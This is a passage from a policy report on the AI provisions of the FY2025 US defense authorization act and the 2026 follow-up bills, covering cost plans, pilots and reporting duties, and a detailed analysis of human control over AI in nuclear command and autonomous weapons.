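The plan was due by 21 June 2025. The Secretary had to begin carrying it out within 90 days of its completion, which meant by 19 September if the CDAO finished it on the due date. The August reorganization put the CDAO under one of the two officials it had to consult on the plan. It is unconfirmed whether the CDAO completed the plan or whether DoD began to use it.

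Congress also required briefings on the plan's implementation. The first was due on 21 June 2025, the same day as the plan itself and up to three months before anyone had to implement it. DoD could therefore have met every deadline and still had no implementation to report at that briefing. The next was due within a year, by June 2026 at the latest. After that the briefings continue "until 2027", which leaves it unclear whether DoD owes one during 2027. They go to the appropriations committees as well as the armed services committees, so the members who provide the money would hear about the costs.

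The turn to commercial models changes what the estimates would cover. A company that sells access to a finished model has already paid for most of its training data and recovers that cost in the price, where DoD cannot easily see it. DoD still bears the cost of preparing its own data and making sure that vendors do not use that data to train products for other customers. Congress anticipated the second problem by including protection against unauthorized use in the plan. But a plan for estimating costs does not bind vendors as a contract term would, and Section 1533 itself places no prohibitions on them.

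### Five smaller duties

The remaining sections in this group call for policies, a working group and better tools. It is unconfirmed whether DoD met any of the deadlines below.

| Section | Duty | Date | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | Adopt policies for using data from aircraft, ships and ground vehicles in their maintenance | 23 December 2025 | A briefing by the same date |
| 236 | Begin a pilot of AI in biotechnology | 23 December 2025 | A report by the same date, then one every second year |
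| 1007 | Encourage the use of AI in financial audits | None | A briefing by 21 June 2025 |
| 1087 | Set up a working group on AI with allies, or designate an existing one | 23 March 2025 | No report required |
| 1531 | Set up an initiative to make AI systems easier to use | None | A briefing by 23 December 2025 |

AI has a fairly modest role in Section 233, much of which is about obstacles that AI cannot remove. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 233* (2024), DoD must draw up a strategy for investing in AI and other automation to sort and label maintenance data. Manufacturers treat some of the data from their vehicles as proprietary, so Congress also told DoD to work with them on opening it up and, in most cases, to use government-owned labeling systems. DoD must also review whether its classification rules keep maintenance data from people who could use it. These steps are preconditions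 for the kind of software that the Section 237 pilot is meant to test, but the policies were due ten months after the pilot had to start.

The biotechnology pilot has a firmer structure than the one in Section 237. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024) requires DoD to work through partnerships with outside organizations. DoD may let its partners use its laboratories, for a fee, to check an AI model's output by experiment. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes the underlying proposal as a "sandbox" in which DoD and industry can securely develop uses for AI in biotechnology. The pilot ends after five years, and a year before that the Secretary must give Congress a plan, with costs, for making it permanent. The reports must be unclassified, although they may have a classified annex, so this section will be one of the easier ones for outsiders to follow if DoD or Congress releases them.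 The first report may have contained little, because it was due on the last day the pilot could begin.

Section 1007 began as a House amendment by Representative David Schweikert, which appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* (2024). Besides encouraging AI in audits, Congress directed the CDAO to oversee the adoption of AI in financial management, in coordination with DoD's Inspector General, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1007*. This role is slightly awkward for the Inspector General, who is responsible for auditing the accounts that these tools would help produce. Congress included a section with the same title, updated to fiscal year 2026, in the next year's act, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007*.

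Besides covering audits, the Section 1007 briefing had to update Congress on DoD's June 2023 Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, according to Akin Gump. This was the Act's most direct request for an account of DoD's progress in adopting AI. Hegseth issued a new AI Acceleration Strategy less than seven months after the briefing was due, so even a briefing delivered on time would soon have been out of date. Kraus reports that the new strategy aims for an "AI-first" military and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down.

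Under AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087*, the working group with allies is to compare AI tools, write a shared strategy and find ways to make its members' systems work together, for example when they share intelligence. The Secretary decides which countries to invite and must try to ensure that each keeps control, under its own export laws, of any technical data it produces for a joint project. Without that control, an ally might hesitate to contribute work that another member could then restrict. The group ends on 30 September 2028 unless the Secretary extends it. Since DoD could designate an existing group and does not have to report to Congress, this duty may be the hardest of the five to check.

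Section 1531 deals with cognitive ergonomics in AI, or designing systems to suit the way people perceive, remember and decide. The CDAO and two under secretaries had to brief Congress on existing research, its gaps and the tools available. They then had 90 days to produce a plan for considering human factors while DoD is still developing or choosing a system. The plan must include guidance on how to describe the "appropriate levels of human judgment" required by Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomous weapons. The section states that it does not limit the Secretary's authority to develop or buy AI-enabled weapons.

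If the officials gave the briefing on the last permitted day, the plan for making AI systems easier to use was due by 23 March 2026. DoD began offering commercial AI to its staff through GenAI.mil in December 2025, before that date.

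## AI in nuclear command and in weapons

Section 1638 concerns nuclear command and control: the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, carry the President's orders and govern the use of nuclear weapons. It contains a sense of Congress about where AI could help and a statement of policy about what AI should not damage.

### What the two sentences cover

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* includes a sense of Congress favoring the "considered use" of AI for several purposes. AI could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, and it could make planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage. It could also improve the models scientists use in stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. For early warning, Congress endorses using AI to protect the networks but does not mention using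 it to interpret sensor data. Congress also calls for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

The statement of policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress did not define the term. In arms control, "safeguards" usually means international inspections of civilian nuclear material, but here it presumably means protections against accidental or unauthorized use. Congress named three things that AI might undermine:

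- "the functionality of weapons systems", which would include the locks that keep a warhead from arming without a code;
- "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning the check that an order is genuine;
- the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

A positive action is something a person does deliberately, such as turning a key. A missile that launches unless somebody stops it requires no positive action, even if an officer watches it the whole time.

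The policy refers to the "execution" of the President's decisions, which happens after the President has decided. AGORA's summary describes the section more broadly, as protecting "human decision-making with respect to the use of nuclear weapons". Congress may well have wanted that, but the enacted wording presupposes a decision by the President and does not cover how the President makes it.

### Three uses of AI

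If the President ordered a strike and software authenticated the order and fired the missile with no crew involved, that would clearly conflict with the policy, because no person would take a positive action to carry out the decision. Software that launched without any order would be worse, because it would also bypass the validation of commands.

A harder case is a system that the President approves in advance to fire if sensors detect nuclear explosions on US soil and all contact with commanders is lost. The President has made a decision and someone has switched the system on, but that could be weeks before the launch. The purpose of the clause suggests that a person must act at the time of launch, but the wording alone does not settle whether the earlier action is enough.

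Software that sorts satellite and radar data, discards what it classifies as false alarms and passes the rest to officers leaves all three named safeguards intact: the weapons work as designed, the order is genuine and people carry it out. Yet if the software mistakes a space launch for an attack, the President may have only minutes to decide on the basis of false information. Congress introduced the three safeguards with "whether through", which reads like a complete list, although one could argue that accurate warning is itself a nuclear safeguard. The call for "particular care" comes closer to covering such mistakes, but it is only an opinion and seems to concern intruders more than errors.

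Software that drafts the President's options is even more clearly outside the policy, because the President still chooses and people still carry out the decision. Such software might match weapons to targets, estimate casualties and rank the resulting plans. The sense of Congress even supports using AI in planning. But selecting the options influences the President's choice. If the software leaves out the option of waiting for better information, a President under time pressure may not think to ask for it.

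The section creates no enforceable ban, even on a fully automatic launch. Congress wrote "should not" instead of "may not", made no official responsible, set no penalty and asked for no report. A court would be unlikely to enforce the section. The word "requires" in AGORA's summary, which describes the section as requiring AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards, is too strong. The section's practical value is that an officer can cite it when reviewing a proposed system and a member of Congress can ask how a program complies. It is also harder to undo than executive policy, which a new administration can rewrite without Congress.

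### Where the wording came from

The idea was already executive policy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sponsored the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was the only Republican among them. The bill would have barred federal funds for autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it. The funding ban would have been much stronger than Section 1638, because it would have legally prohibited officials from spending money on such systems.

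Markey tried again on 23 July 2024 with an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, joined by Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Martin Heinrich. The amendment is a single sentence based on the Nuclear Posture Review (Congressional Record, 2024). This would have made it US policy for a person to take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

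The word "informing" would have made Markey's policy much broader, covering both early-warning software and software that drafts options, since both inform the President. The policy would have called for a person to take part in each job without banning AI from either. It was no more enforceable, since it was also only a statement of policy.

The Senate ordered Markey's amendment "to lie on the table", so it could still be taken up when the Senate debated the bill, but that debate never took place. Akin Gump traces the enacted section to the House bill instead. It is unconfirmed how much the negotiators changed the House's wording or why they did not use Markey's. One plausible reason is that Markey's wording was too broad. Warning systems already process sensor data automatically, and DoD might have worried that "all actions critical to informing" the President would require a person at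 every stage.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The compromise text of the Act came out three weeks later, but the House had passed its bill in June, so Section 1638 was not necessarily a response to the meeting. The leaders' statement concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Section 1638 concerns carrying out that decision. The statement also created no legal duty and gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

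### A historic first or a partial step

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. That is wrong, because the Nuclear Posture Review came two years earlier. Encode's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, makes the narrower claim that there had been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems. This is more plausible, and no public record of an earlier law was found.

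Encode is less reliable on what the section does. It wrote in its announcement that the measure "ensures" human control over the final authorization, which a statement of policy cannot do. It also described the policy as allowing AI in early-warning capabilities, although Congress only expressed a favorable opinion, and only about the security of the networks. Encode had a stake in a generous reading because, by its own account, it helped develop key parts of the section and led a coalition of former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts that lobbied both armed services committees.

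The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, welcomed the section in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, published shortly before Biden signed the Act, but asked Congress to extend the policy the following year. It wanted human control over every strategic decision to escalate the level of violence permitted in a theater of operations. The group argued that AI "should never decide whether to start a war", even if it might be able to select a suitable target.

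There is a good case for a rule that covers earlier decisions to escalate as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear crisis may well grow out of a conventional war, and by the time anyone considers a nuclear strike, those earlier decisions may have left the President with few good options.

It is hard to decide what counts as strategic. A commander who lets drones cross a border has plainly escalated, but one who lets defensive weapons fire at a greater range may have too. The proposal also leaves the other gaps in Section 1638 open. It covers only decisions that AI makes, so a person could still start a war because of faulty AI analysis. A broader statement of policy would also be no easier to enforce than a narrow one. The Center for AI Policy therefore describes the section's limits better than Encode does, though Encode makes the stronger claim about its place in legislative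 history.

### Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

For other weapons, Congress mostly asked for information. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and, for many systems, senior-level review before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban these weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Congress had asked for guidance on it in the human-factors initiative of Section 1531.

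Section 1066 requires yearly reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that DoD has approved and deployed. This may be the Act's most useful check on weapons, because members of Congress who know which systems passed review can ask why. However, DoD's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some systems from senior review, such as certain operator-supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks. Those systems might not be listed as approved, but they should still be listed if deployed. Whether DoD has delivered a report is unconfirmed.

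Section 235 concerns target recognition algorithms, which pick out objects such as tanks or missile launchers in images and other sensor data. A weapon that selects its own targets depends on these algorithms, though they do not decide whether to fire. An algorithm that works well in the desert may fail in snow or against a decoy. Congress required trials by 1 June and 1 September 2025 and made the CDAO responsible for them. DoD moved the CDAO's office under a new superior 18 days before the September date. No public record was found of the trials or their results.

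In Section 1534, Congress asked whether DoD should have one or more centers of excellence for AI-enabled weapons. According to AGORA, the Secretary had to consider giving the work to organizations that existed when the Act became law. A center would collect lessons from across DoD about AI weapons and countermeasures, train staff, and work with industry and universities. It would also work with foreign partners on safety guidelines and standards. The only partner Congress named was Ukraine, which has used drones heavily in its war with Russia.

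The Secretary's report was due by 21 June 2025. A plan and a briefing were to follow only if the Secretary found a center both advisable and feasible. The Secretary's conclusion is unconfirmed.

### Attempts at firmer rules in 2026

Directive 3000.09 is executive policy, and the executive branch began to change it in 2026. Liang reports that in January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A dispute between DoD and Anthropic followed when the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June, President Trump told DoD to rewrite the directive. Whether DoD has finished is unconfirmed.

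Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, responded with bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113. Senators Adam Schiff, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand also had proposals. The Senate Armed Services Committee mainly followed a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and added substantial parts of Kelly's. Liang does not list S. 4113 among the committee's sources, and finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. No public record was found of further action on Slotkin's bill.

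Section 1647 of the committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, would bar the Secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The table compares this section with the two earlier texts.

| Text | AI launches a weapon | AI filters warning data | AI drafts options | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
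| Section 1638 (enacted 2024) | Covered, when carrying out an order | Not covered | Not covered | Policy: AI "should not" |
| Markey's amendment (2024, not enacted) | Covered | Covered: a human in the loop | Covered: a human in the loop | Policy only |
| Section 1647 of S. 4784 (2026, pending) | Covered, if AI makes the decision | No ban | No ban, but testing and review might apply | Prohibition: the Secretary "may not" |

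The new ban in Section 1647 concerns the decision itself, so it would complement Section 1638, the existing policy on carrying out that decision. Gillibrand's bill would have come closer to covering the drafting of options by banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

Any other statute that provides otherwise overrides the ban. The committee also limited the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. A system that decided on a nuclear launch would probably qualify, but surveillance software would not, which casts doubt on the same section's ban on unlawfully monitoring people in the United States. In addition, nothing in the section may prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a crisis or war. A nuclear launch would almost certainly happen in a crisis or war, so a future administration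 could cite this clause against the ban.

For conventional weapons, the committee would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make it DoD's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. DoD would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses and report every year until 2037. Approvals would expire after three years. The committee tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its two levels describe how dangerous a system's failure would be and don't specify what a person must do. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon only as far as practicable and "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that its design made supervision inappropriate. According to Liang, the office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

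The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is less detailed. It would require DoD to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. DoD would therefore choose the wording of rules meant to limit its own conduct, at a time when the President has already ordered a rewrite.

Neither version is law. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On 14 July a motion for the Senate to take up the bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The bill's supporters filed a new motion on 27 July. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported.

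In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final act. No public record of a compromise text was found as of 5 December 2026. The delay is not unusual, since the negotiators for fiscal year 2025 released their text on 7 December, but both bills will lapse if Congress does not finish by early January.
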